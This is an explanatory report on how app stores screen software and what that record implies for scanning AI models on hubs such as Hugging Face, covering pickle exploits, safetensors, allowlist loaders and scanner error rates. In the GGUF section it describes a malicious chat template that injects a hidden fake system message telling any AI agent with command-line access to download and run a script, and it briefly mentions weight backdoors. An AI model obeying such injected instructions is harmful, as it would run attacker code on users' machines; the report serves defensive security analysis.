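# App-store screening of third-party software and what its record implies for vetting AI models on public hubs

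## How app stores and model hubs decide what to publish

An app store is an online service through which people install software from outside developers. Apple runs the App Store and Google runs Google Play. These are official stores because each company also makes the phone's operating system. An app market that anyone else runs is a third-party market, and sideloading means installing an app from outside any market, such as from a web page. Official stores screen what developers submit, which means checking it in order to block, label or remove harmful software. Some malicious apps still reach users, and opinions differ widely on how much that counts against screening.

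Like an app store, a model hub distributes other people's software, in this case trained AI models that anyone can upload or download. Hugging Face is the largest, and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists Kaggle and ModelScope among the others. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 752,269 models on Hugging Face in July 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that the number had passed 3 million by September 2026, when Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion.

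Malicious uploads have turned up on Hugging Face too, and the company now scans for them. App stores have done this kind of work for longer, so their record is the obvious place to look for what such scanning can achieve. However, an official store approves an app before the public can install it, while Hugging Face scans and labels a model after publishing it.

### How an app reaches the store

A developer first needs an account. Apple can refuse an enrollment or later terminate the account for fraud. Google requires developer verification, which ties each account to a real person or company. The developer then submits a finished app and its description. Apple also asks for a working login for the reviewer and notes on any non-obvious features.

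Software examines the app before a person does. The clearest public account of this step comes from Epic Games v. Apple, the 2021 trial in which a game company challenged Apple's control of its store. Apple's internal documents, summarized in MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store*, describe a tool named Mercury that performs static and dynamic analysis. Static analysis means examining a file without running it. Mercury uses it to check things such as the app's size, its in-app purchases and its entitlements, which are the special capabilities it requests from the system. Dynamic analysis means running the software in a controlled environment to see how it behaves, including how much battery it uses, which files it opens and whether it asks for the camera or microphone.

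Each method can catch things the other misses. Suppose an app contains a routine that copies the user's contacts, but only after 1 March. A static tool can find the routine in February, but a dynamic test run that month won't trigger it. If the app instead downloads the routine from a server while running, the submitted file doesn't contain it, and only a dynamic test could detect it.

Apple states that experts then review every app, and its *App Review* gives a wait of less than 24 hours for 90% of submissions. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), machine learning systems now compare apps with one another and flag suspicious changes in updates, so that reviewers can spend their time on the doubtful cases. Google also combines automated checks with human review. According to its *Keeping Google Play & Android app ecosystems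 safe in 2025*, automated checks alert developers to common problems before they submit, every published app goes through more than 10,000 safety checks, and generative AI models help human reviewers find malicious patterns.

An app that fails review gets a list of the guidelines it broke. The developer can fix the problems and resubmit, or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. Most rejections have little to do with malware. Over 40% of the unresolved issues in Apple's queue concern completeness, such as crashes, broken links and placeholder text, so the number of rejected apps is a poor measure of how many are dangerous.

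Updates go through the same review as new apps, but reviewers see only the version the developer submits. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* address this gap by banning hidden or dormant features and downloaded code that changes what an app does. Some developers break both rules. Bait-and-switch apps pass review in a harmless form, such as a puzzle or calculator, and change their behaviour afterwards; Apple removed nearly 59,000 of them in 2025. Google rechecks apps after publication for a similar reason. Apple also takes reports from the public about apps already on sale, and its penalty for trying to trick the review process is removal of the app and expulsion from the developer program.

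The two companies treat apps from outside their official stores differently. Apple has had to allow third-party app stores on the iPhone in the European Union and Japan, and in June it announced the same for Brazil (Apple, 2026). In the EU, developers can also offer apps from their own websites. But Apple still checks all these apps before they are released, through a process it calls notarization, in which automated tools and a human reviewer apply a subset of the App Store guidelines. The subset includes the bans on hidden features and downloaded code but leaves out most of the rules on offensive content. MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls EU App Store Fees to Settle Digital Markets Act Dispute* (2026) reports that Apple is keeping notarization under the revised EU terms of August 2026.

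On Android, Google checks sideloaded apps on the device. Its built-in scanner, Play Protect, examines apps from every source and warns the user or blocks the app. In 185 countries and territories, it also blocks the installation of sideloaded apps that request permissions often abused in financial fraud. Google planned to extend developer verification beyond its own store during 2026, which would identify the developers of sideloaded apps as well.

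### What a model repository contains

A model repository is one entry on a hub. It consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. It also contains a configuration file that describes the model's structure, a page of documentation, often a chat template and sometimes ordinary program code. Few users open these files. A software library on the user's machine downloads the repository and loads the model, usually in response to a single line of code.

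The most obvious hazard is the program code. An entry in the configuration file can direct the library to Python files in the same repository that contain parts of the model. If the user has set an option named `trust_remote_code`, the library runs those files. An attacker used this method in November 2026, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), and the malicious code ran before the library had read any weights. One of the attacker's repositories contained no weights. Leaving the option off is safer, but this safeguard has had flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library, that could let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

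Whether the weights file itself can run code depends on its format, and three formats matter most here.

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and the popular framework PyTorch uses it for model weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and that those instructions can import and call functions. If one of those functions is `exec`, which runs text as Python code, loading the file can run any code its author chose and still produce a working model.

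Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this. A file holds only tensors (arrays of numbers) and a short header listing them, and loading it does not run any code from the file. The loader also rejects a file if its tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header, so no other data can follow them.

GGUF packs a language model's weights, metadata and chat template into a single file for use on a personal computer. Programs that load the file read only the parts its header points to. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found that attackers had exploited this by appending a complete Windows program after the last tensor, where it did not affect how the model ran.

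In 2024, Zhao and colleagues rated 15 model file formats by their exposure to malicious code. Pickle and related formats were the most exposed. Several TensorFlow and Keras formats fell in the middle because they allow custom operations that can carry code. Safetensors and GGUF were both rated safe, based on what was known at the time. GGUF's rating was reasonable for what it measured, which was the risk of code running when a program loads the file. It did not cover instructions to the model that a file can contain.

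The chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, and it runs before every reply. The common programs for running GGUF models run it in a restricted engine, so it cannot reach the operating system directly, but it can add sentences that the user never sees. In one case Düzgün describes, when a trigger phrase appeared, the template inserted a fake system message with instructions for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Models in the safetensors format come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so choosing a safe format for the weights does not prevent this attack.

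### From upload to a user's machine

As of July 2026, Hugging Face's public documentation describes the following procedure. An uploader saves files to a repository in a step called a commit, which triggers a scan of every file. The scan can take a few minutes. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed. Public repositories do not wait for approval at any stage.

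The labels are based on results from five scanners. One is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Antivirus programs rely heavily on comparing new files with signatures, which are recorded patterns of known malicious software. The standard demonstration uses the EICAR file, a harmless line of text that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. Hugging Face keeps a sample repository named after it. Signatures work well on malicious files that have already been catalogued but are much weaker against new ones.

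ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, so Hugging Face wrote its own scanner. It reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them, lists the functions that the file would import, and highlights the suspicious ones. For example, Hugging Face marks one file in its test repository *unsafe-model* as unsafe and lists `exec` as the detected import. The scanner uses a denylist, a list of forbidden operations, so an attacker can get past it with a dangerous function that is not on the list. An allowlist instead names the only operations permitted. Hugging Face has suggested one that would accept, for instance, everything in the numerical library NumPy and flag any import not on the list. But harmless models use unlisted functions too, and Ali and Case cite an allowlist tool that refused to load 20% of them.

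Three outside companies supply the rest. Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. JFrog's scanner goes beyond listing imports and analyses any code it finds for malicious use, because, as Hugging Face notes, code inside a model file is not always malicious. The newest is VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. It announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on the hub's file pages, where users can read them before downloading (VirusTotal, 2025).

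If a scanner flags a file, Hugging Face warns visitors on the repository's page and advises the owner to delete the file. The documentation mentions no block on the download. In the company forum thread *About unsafe file on hugging face*, a reply to Harsh12 describes the label as just a warning to users and the owner. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examines a case from May 2026 in which a repository was still public after Hugging Face had flagged it as unsafe. Its pickle files ran commands and contacted outside servers as soon as a program loaded them.

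Someone who downloads a model through a program instead of a browser may not see the message. Protect AI reported in an early review of the hub that flagged models loaded without any notice to the user. A reply in the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results* suggests that a program can request the scan results for a repository, but its developer has to think to include that request.

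In November 2026 Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that belonged to the attacker in the ThreatRoundup story, on the day the attack began. Dobler (2026) reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face also blocked the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün had found. Those five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November.

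Phones also restrict apps after download. A phone runs each app in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach on the device, and Apple's rules confine an app to its own storage area. Code in a pickle file normally has no such limits and runs with all the privileges of the program that loaded it. In the May case, those privileges were enough to read the machine's list of user accounts and its environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The same mistake by a scanner can therefore harm a model user more than a phone user.

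### When a check is wrong

A false positive is a harmless item that a check flags as malicious. JFrog gives the example of a harmless test file that scanners on Hugging Face marked as unsafe, even though the file's name said that any detection would be a false positive. A false negative is a malicious item that passes as harmless. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on the hub and no scanner detected it.

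How much either error matters depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. A scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless repositories would raise about 32,700 false alarms, and only one alarm in roughly 6,500 would be real. Düzgün's count covers only GGUF models, so the true base rate is probably higher. Even if it were a hundred times higher, about 65 of every 66 alarms would be false. This is a large part of why a hub might prefer a warning to an automatic block, and why its users might learn to ignore the warnings.

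### Where opinion divides

There are roughly three views of what screening can achieve. One is that store review, though imperfect, keeps a good deal of harm away from users, and that model hubs would benefit from doing more of it. Others expect less from inspection and prefer limits, such as a sandbox on the phone or a format like safetensors on the hub, so that a malicious file can do little damage if a scanner misses it. The most pessimistic view is that nobody can vet model weights the way stores vet apps. Weights can contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger occurs in the input, and because it is stored in the learned numbers, there is no import or routine for a scanner to find. Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can help settle: how much malicious material gets through, whether checking can keep up with the number of submissions,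 how closely scanners and reviewers examine each one, how long a new threat or a later change goes unnoticed, and who is held responsible when an upload does harm.

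## The case that store review works, though imperfectly

The fullest defence of store review comes from trial evidence, because Apple has had to justify its process in court. In Epic v. Apple, Epic wanted other companies to be able to distribute iPhone apps, and Apple argued that its exclusive control over distribution kept users safe. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case without a jury over sixteen days. In her *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), she rejected some of Apple's security claims but found that app review has a real benefit and explained where it comes from.

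The two sides disagreed about what security means. Epic's expert witness, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens, defined it as preventing an app from acting without authorization or exposing the user's data. Apple's expert, Aviel Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, also included protection from apps that do harm with the user's permission, such as a children's app that asks for a home address or a tic-tac-toe game that asks to use the camera and microphone. There is no technical reason for a phone to block either one. The court found that Apple's approach helped security under both definitions.

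### Four layers, and what a person adds

According to the District Court, Apple protects iPhones from malware in at least four ways. It scans software for known malware. It requires developers to sign their code with a registered certificate, so that Apple can trace malware to a developer and exclude code from unknown sources. It uses the sandbox to stop apps from doing anything the user has not authorized. Finally, it reviews apps for the store, using both automated checks and human reviewers.

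Only the last layer depends on the store. The phone's own software can apply the other three wherever an app comes from, so Mickens argued that review adds very little. The court disagreed because the sandbox relies on the user's judgment. An app needs the user's permission to see their photos, and users often grant it by mistake. Craig Federighi, who runs software engineering at Apple, described malware that poses as a dating app, asks for access to photos, then encrypts them and demands a ransom. The sandbox works as designed during this attack, but the user still loses the photos. Epic did not explain how an operating system could prevent this attack.

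This kind of attack, called social engineering, tricks a person instead of breaking the software. The court had evidence that it was the main way malware spread. Nokia had reported in 2020 that most smartphone malware arrived through apps disguised as something popular, such as a free copy of Microsoft Word.

Human reviewers are useful because they can notice when an app is not what it claims to be. They compare the app with its marketing description and consider whether the permissions it requests make sense for its purpose. A tic-tac-toe game that requests health data is suspicious even if none of its code matches known malware. Rubin added that automated tools learn from past threats and therefore do worse against new ones. Trystan Kosmynka, the head of App Review, testified that the review team had found new threats and well-hidden features that Apple's tools had missed.

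The court thought these tasks were straightforward but that a computer could not do them. The second point is now dated. By early 2025, AI assisted more than 92% of Google's human reviews for harmful apps, and current language models can easily compare an app's description with its list of permissions. The benefit the court identified comes from checking an app against its own claims, and a person doesn't have to do all of that checking.

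### Whether it matters that there is one store

Apple also had to show that review works better when a single company controls distribution. Rubin argued that security is only as strong as its weakest link. If a phone accepts apps from ten stores, an attacker only needs to get past the store with the weakest review and then persuade people to download the app there. The District Court agreed, finding that Google's own store was secure but that various third-party Android stores let blacklisted apps operate. Unrestricted sideloading would be worse because probably nobody could review those apps, and even Mickens called it "absolute mayhem." The court concluded that central distribution through the App Store increases security, mainly by thwarting social engineering.

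The court reached the same conclusion for security in Rubin's broader sense. A phone can detect when an app opens the camera roll, but not whether the words a user types into a form are private. Whether content is offensive also depends on context, since nudity may be fine in a medical app and unacceptable in a game. Epic pointed to scams and school-shooting games that Apple had approved, but the court replied that such anecdotes do not show what the store would have looked like without review.

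That is a fair reply, but Apple had no such comparison either. The finding rests on an argument about how attacks work, supported by industry reports. Nobody measured infections on iPhones with and without central review. The court declined to decide whether Android was less secure than iOS, because Android also had weaker sandboxing and lacked app certification, either of which could affect the amount of malware. Federighi testified that Macs, which accept apps from outside Apple's store, had a malware problem compared with iPhones. The court gave this little weight, partly because Apple had tools for collecting malware data on Macs but none on iPhones.

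In its account of 2024, Google examined major malware families that exploit the permissions most associated with financial fraud. It reported that more than 95% of their installations came from sideloading through browsers, messaging apps or file managers. This is what one would expect if review makes it hard for criminals to distribute malware through the official store. The evidence is indirect, though, because the figure doesn't show how much of this malware was ever submitted to Google Play.

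Apple made its case again in London, in a class action on behalf of about 36 million UK users. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's judgment in *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025) records a further argument for keeping review and distribution together. Apple argued that a company that runs the only store can monitor an app after approving it, through user ratings, complaints and purchase records, and can control how the developer advertises it. Federighi gave the example of a developer who submits a simple app with a password function, then later convinces users that it belongs to their bank. If the developer could advertise and sell the app elsewhere, Apple's reviewers might never see the false claim.

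The Tribunal accepted that Apple's control of distribution contributes to iPhone security. It could not say how much, since Apple had also verified developers and required signed code for years before Google did. It thought the loss of information was a marginal problem that companies could reduce by sharing data. It ruled that Apple's ban on other stores was out of proportion to the benefit.

Apple lost that case, but even the London claimants were content to keep app review. By the end of the trial, their main proposal was that Apple should keep reviewing every iPhone app against its full guidelines, whichever store sold it. Federighi agreed that this was possible in principle. The District Court had also found that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere. Both judgments therefore support checking apps more strongly than they support having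 only one store.

Rubin's evidence calls for some caution. The Tribunal described its overall tenor as advocacy for Apple and did not find it helpful, though it was just as critical of Wenke Lee, the security expert on the other side. In the Competition Appeal Tribunal's uncorrected *Transcript of Trial (Day 11)* (2025), Rubin said under cross-examination that he thought this was the fourth time he had acted for Apple as an expert. He accepted that his first report had relied on no internal Apple documents and that he had made extensive use of statements by Apple's witnesses. This matters for his claims about how well Apple's process performs, because most of the information behind them came from Apple, but it doesn't weaken the argument about social engineering, which anyone can assess.

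### How often review fails

The District Court agreed with Epic that review is imperfect. Apple had limited ability to stop bait-and-switch apps, which the court called "Jekyll and Hyde" apps, and some other malware got through. The court said these problems seemed to predate Apple's use of dynamic analysis, which may have reduced them. It still considered the overall error rate relatively small, based mainly on testimony from a former head of app review, who put it at around 15% in 2015. Federighi said the rate was generally small, and Kosmynka told the court, "We certainly miss some but it's a small fraction" (Courthouse News, *Apple Overstates Security Benefits of App Store Business Model, Expert Testifies*).

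The order does not define the 15%. It could be the share of malicious apps that reviewers approved, or the share of all their decisions that were wrong, including rejections of harmless apps. If reviewers handle 100,000 submissions and 100 are malicious, the first definition means that 15 malicious apps reach the store. Under the second, reviewers make 15,000 mistakes, nearly all of them about harmless apps, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 malicious apps could get through. The order also leaves unclear whether an error had to involve malware or could be a breach of any guideline, and how Apple found its errors, since the figure would omit any that nobody noticed.

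The claimants in London gave the Tribunal a more recent figure for how many apps turn out to be malicious after review, and used it to argue that Apple had little to fear from other stores. The figure is redacted in the public version of the judgment. The Tribunal also saw evidence of malicious apps that Apple had missed. It concluded that complete assurance is not realistic and that a low failure rate does not undermine what Apple is trying to do.

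The most defensible case for review is that a check that stops most malicious apps still makes attacks more expensive. Federighi told the Tribunal that this is the purpose of having several layers, because an attacker who must defeat all of them may find the attack unprofitable. Even if the court's 15% did refer to malicious apps, reviewers would still have stopped the other 85%. The weakness of this argument is that the public cannot verify the actual rate.

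### What the rejection counts show

Apple and Google publish much larger numbers each year. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions reviewed and 2,093,244 rejected, or 23%. The report counts submissions rather than apps, so an app rejected four times before approval adds four rejections. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

Apple cited the safety section of its guidelines in 151,159 cases, only about 7% of all rejections, and the performance section in 1,354,418. A submission can break rules in several sections, so the categories add up to more than the total. The safety figure is a poor count of dangerous apps because that section includes rules on objectionable content and leaves out some serious problems. Apple separately reported more than 443,000 rejections for privacy violations in 2025, nearly three times the safety figure,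 so most of these must fall under other sections.

But better categories would not solve the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows how many harmful apps developers submitted. If a store receives 1,000 malicious apps one year and blocks 900, then receives 5,000 the next year and blocks 2,000, the number it blocks more than doubles while the share it catches falls from 90% to 40%. After both Apple and Epic had cited rejection rates, the District Court observed in a footnote that reviewers can approve or reject an app for good or bad reasons, so the rate does not measure how often they are wrong.

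Counting the harmful apps that got through would help show how well review works, but a store can count only the ones it later finds. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025. That might reflect many failures by reviewers, diligent work afterwards, or both.

Google's figures show the same problem over time. Google counts apps it blocked from publication for breaking any of its policies, although headlines sometimes call them all malicious. The table lists these apps alongside the malicious apps that Play Protect found outside the official store. The figures come from Google's annual accounts, which heise online's *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025* compares.

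| Year | Apps blocked from Google Play | New malicious apps found outside Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.28 million | 5 million |
| 2024 | 2.36 million | 13 million |
| 2025 | 1.75 million | 27 million |

When the number of blocked apps rose in 2024, Google said better AI had enabled it to stop more bad apps than ever. When the number fell by about a quarter the next year, Google said its protections were discouraging people from submitting bad apps. Both explanations may be true, but if a rise and a fall both count as success, nobody can use the number to judge whether screening is working.

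The fall in 2025 could mean that attackers submitted fewer bad apps, perhaps because Google now verifies developers and runs checks before submission, or that they submitted as many as before and got more of them past the reviewers. The rise in detections in the table's last column gives some support to the first explanation, since it suggests that attackers moved elsewhere. But the scanning method behind those detections was new in 2023, and Play Protect went from scanning 200 billion apps a day in 2024 to 350 billion in 2025, so some of the rise must come from more extensive scanning. Google Play's review also missed malware in 2025. According to heise online, 77 apps with 19 million installations between them were found in August to contain banking malware.

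Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. gHacks' *Google Blocked Over 2.3 Million Risky Android Apps in 2024* (2025) lists 1.5 million blocked apps for 2022, which makes the number look as if it rose sharply in 2023. But a footnote in Google's *How we fought bad apps and bad actors in 2023* (2024) explains that, to meet EU reporting rules, the company had started counting violations by the number of notices it sent to developers. That change could account for some or all of the increase.

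Apple's totals are open to the same doubt. 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024* gives 7,771,599 submissions and 1,931,400 rejections for that year. Submissions grew by 17% in 2025, while the share Apple rejected fell from about 25% to 23%. Developers may have learned to follow the rules, or busier reviewers may have let more through.

### What this view recommends for model hubs

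Neither court considered AI models, but much of their reasoning applies to hubs. Most obviously, it supports checking a model before the public can download it and withholding it if it fails. Hugging Face instead scans models after publishing them. Rubin thought it unwise to trust users with malicious apps and try to limit what the apps could do only after they were downloaded. A hub that relies on warnings puts even more trust in users, since they also have to notice the warning.

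A hub that followed this view would also compare what a repository claims to be with what it contains. Some mismatches would be easy to spot, such as a model repository with no weights, like the one in the November 2026 attack. A model that needs `trust_remote_code` resembles a game that asks for camera access. The request is reasonable for a new design that the software library does not yet support, but suspicious for a copy of a common model. Weights are harder to judge this way, because a model with a backdoor could still do its stated task when a reviewer tests it.

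Defenders of review could also point out that Apple handled 9.1 million submissions in 2025, about three times the number of models on Hugging Face. Apple argued that full review might not scale if it had to cover apps sold elsewhere, but the District Court answered that this depended on how many reviewers Apple could find and how much it chose to spend. A hub's capacity would partly depend on the same things, though it would also have to recheck repositories whenever their owners changed them.

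The argument for a single store is much harder to apply to AI models. An iPhone can block apps that Apple has not approved, whereas an ordinary computer will load a model from any hub or web page. An attacker rejected by Hugging Face could upload the same files elsewhere. The courts' other finding, that review can be separate from distribution, is more useful. A hub or an independent body could inspect a model and sign the exact files it had approved, and the programs that load models could check for that signature wherever the files came from. Apple does something similar on the Mac, where developers can distribute an app themselves and users see a warning if Apple has not checked it.

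## The case for relying on device limits and safe file formats

A signature on an approved model is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. The alternative is to limit what software can do, so that a mistaken approval does less harm. James Mickens, Epic's expert witness, made this argument about the iPhone.

According to the District Court's summary of his evidence, Mickens argued that the operating system supplies all the key protections and app review adds only a secondary check. The protections leave decisions to the operating system and the user instead of the app. The phone also keeps each app's memory separate and loads code at unpredictable addresses, which makes programming errors harder to exploit.

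Such limits are attractive because they work even if nobody has recognised an app as malicious. A reviewer examines one version of an app on one day, whereas the sandbox applies every time the app runs. A bait-and-switch app that begins its malicious behaviour a month after approval can still use only its own storage and whatever permissions the user has granted. The limits also apply to apps from a store that reviews them carelessly. Mickens testified that Android, which allows other stores, was in the same "rough equivalence class" as the iPhone for security, although the court did not settle that point. Apple itself had once considered relying on signed code for security while letting iPhone developers distribute their apps freely.

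The court replied that the user still makes the final decision and can be tricked, as in the example of the fake dating app. Mickens conceded that the phone's own protections do not stop scams. He had left scams and copycat apps out of his analysis, and said that including them might change his opinion of human review. His argument is therefore much stronger for apps that attack the phone than for apps that deceive its owner.

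That objection looks weaker for model files. A photo editor needs the user's photos, so the phone has to ask for permission. Weights are only numbers, and loading them should not require access to anything else on the machine. A program can therefore block anything else a model file tries to do, and it doesn't need to ask the user first. In practice this means using a file format that carries no code, or a loader that permits only listed operations. A user can also run the whole model in isolation.

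### Why a safetensors file cannot run code

A pickle file is dangerous because it can name functions for the loader to call. A malicious model can name a harmful function in the same way that a harmless model names one that assembles a tensor. Both are normal uses of pickle, so the format provides no basis for rejecting either.

Safetensors removes the step in which the loader looks up a Python function named in the file. The loader first reads a header in JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The loader checks those positions and then reads the bytes there as numbers. An attacker who controls every byte can change the labels and the numbers, but the format has no instruction for running a command.

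A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the loader, but the format is simple, so there is less code to get wrong. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives a hard limit of 100 MB for the header. Outside auditors also examined the software before safetensors became the default. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced the result and acknowledged that, for PyTorch files already on the hub, "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files." It also put loading at around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, which gave people who did not care about security a reason to switch.

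### How far safetensors has replaced pickle

Hugging Face describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its hub. How much pickle remains depends on what one counts.

Pickle has become much less common among popular models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used it in 2023. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle model in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% exaggerates the change, since the earlier figure includes old repositories that people still use, but it suggests that most publishers of popular new models have stopped using pickle.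 Those still using it include some large organisations, and the most popular pickle model in the later sample had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Upload counts are less encouraging. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that over two recent quarters users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face, which puts safetensors at about 41% of the combined total. But many of those pickle files probably contain no weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library automatically saves a model's training settings as a small pickle file, and people who adapt a model often upload that file along with safetensors weights. Such files are poor evidence of how people share weights, but they can carry malicious code just as well as larger ones.

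The most detailed download figures are also from March 2025, when repositories containing pickle models received 2.1 billion downloads, up from 500 million two years earlier. About 1.7 billion of these went to repositories that also offered safetensors, and more than 400 million went to repositories with pickle alone. Repositories with only safetensors or GGUF files had far fewer downloads than those with pickle. Kellas and colleagues counted downloads by repository, so their data cannot show which format people loaded when both were available. Safetensors could have accounted for most of the models people loaded that month, or for relatively few.

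There is also some evidence that file format matters to attackers. Ali and Case tested 105,000 Hugging Face models uploaded between late March and early May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 used pickle or a format that can contain pickle data, and none used safetensors. Ali and Case ran each model and watched for harmful activity on the machine, so they could not have caught a model whose only fault was in its answers.

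### Loaders that permit only listed operations

Old pickle models will remain in use for years, and some models contain custom objects that safetensors cannot store. For these, a restricted loader can follow the pickle instructions but refuse any function not on an allowlist. PyTorch has included such a loader, the weights-only unpickler, since 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. It permits tensors, basic data types and a small set of PyTorch functions.

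But harmless models need other functions too. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one model needed something that PyTorch's list did not permit. People had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Flair, a library for analysing text, avoids this problem by switching off the restricted loader. A user of one popular Flair model therefore gets no protection from the loader, and also sees a warning from Hugging Face's scanner about a harmless file. This is worse than the permission prompts that worried the court, because the library's developers have made the choice and the user may never know.

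PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, is meant to solve this by making a separate list for each library. A model file normally doesn't come with the program that created it, but it has to fit the library that will load it. The library's source code defines a class that specifies what the model contains, and PickleBall uses that class to determine what a harmless file should need.

PickleBall starts with the model's class and checks how Python would rebuild an object of that class. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding it, PickleBall adds that function to the list of imports the file is allowed and to a shorter list of allowed calls. Otherwise, it allows the import of the class itself, then examines the class's subclasses and the types of all its components. An image model might contain layers, for example, and each layer might contain tensors. PickleBall repeats the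 process for every new class it finds. The analysis takes a median of 14 seconds and needs to be repeated only when the library changes.

When a user loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces the two lists. If a file tries to import something not on them, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. Many models can therefore load despite gaps in the lists, because the missing item is often an unneeded leftover from training.

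Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. They compared it with PyTorch's loader and two scanners: ModelScan, which checks files against a denylist, and ModelTracer, which watches what a file does while it loads.

| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Harmless models stopped or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
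| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only unpickler | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

Both loaders stopped every malicious model, including two that the researchers had designed to get past scanners. But the comparison is a little unfair to the scanners, because when Ali and Case ran the same 84 files, 16 did nothing except print text. An allowlist blocks any unexpected function, harmful or not, while a scanner that ignores a printed message has arguably made no mistake.

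PickleBall failed to load 51 of the harmless models, about 20%, and few people will keep using a safety tool that fails that often. But 44 of the 51 failures came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models whose files do not always refer to the same component by the same name. PickleBall loaded 182 of the other 189 models, or 96%. The failure rate therefore reflects inconsistent naming in one popular family more than a general limit of allowlists, although a tool for everyday use has to cope with popular models.

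PickleBall also takes some work to set up. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. Ohayon and colleagues argue that making a policy for every library does not scale. They also point out that some functions are useful both to attackers and in harmless models, so a list of allowed functions may be too permissive if it includes them and too strict if it omits them.

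Even a good list leaves some risk, because an attacker might combine permitted functions in a way nobody intended. PickleBall's lists are much longer than most models require. The policy for one widely used library allowed 1,087 imports, but the library's models used five. The list of functions a file may call is shorter, at about 60 for most libraries. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that had worked this way against such a loader, but they did not rule one out.

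### Loading modes presented as safe

A similar problem has already occurred in other software. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines two tools that promise to load a complete model safely. One is the "safe mode" in Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. The other is Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for sharing models made with scikit-learn, a library for more traditional machine learning. Both describe the model's structure in JSON instead of pickle.

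The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, three in Keras and three in Skops. Each could let a malicious file run any code the attacker chose. In two cases, Keras did not sufficiently restrict which Python components a file could use. In two others, the Skops safety check examined one thing while the loader acted on another. The last two involved older or unexpected file types, where the protection did not apply and the user got no warning. Developers fixed all six, but one of the Keras flaws had bypassed the fix for another by misusing components that were still permitted.

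The JSON in Keras and Skops files is plain data, like a safetensors header, but these formats were unsafe because of how their loaders use it. A safetensors loader turns data into arrays of numbers, while the Keras and Skops loaders follow it as directions for building Python objects, which is the step that safetensors removed. Digregorio and colleagues argue that the more a format can express, the more an attacker has to work with. ONNX falls in between, since it limits models to a fixed set of mathematical operations. It can describe a whole model with much less risk, but it does not support every model and is less suitable for further training.

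Google's security team reached a similar conclusion while handling one of the Keras reports. It told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." The Keras developers fixed the flaw anyway, but the fix only helps people who install it, and versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most of the newer ones.

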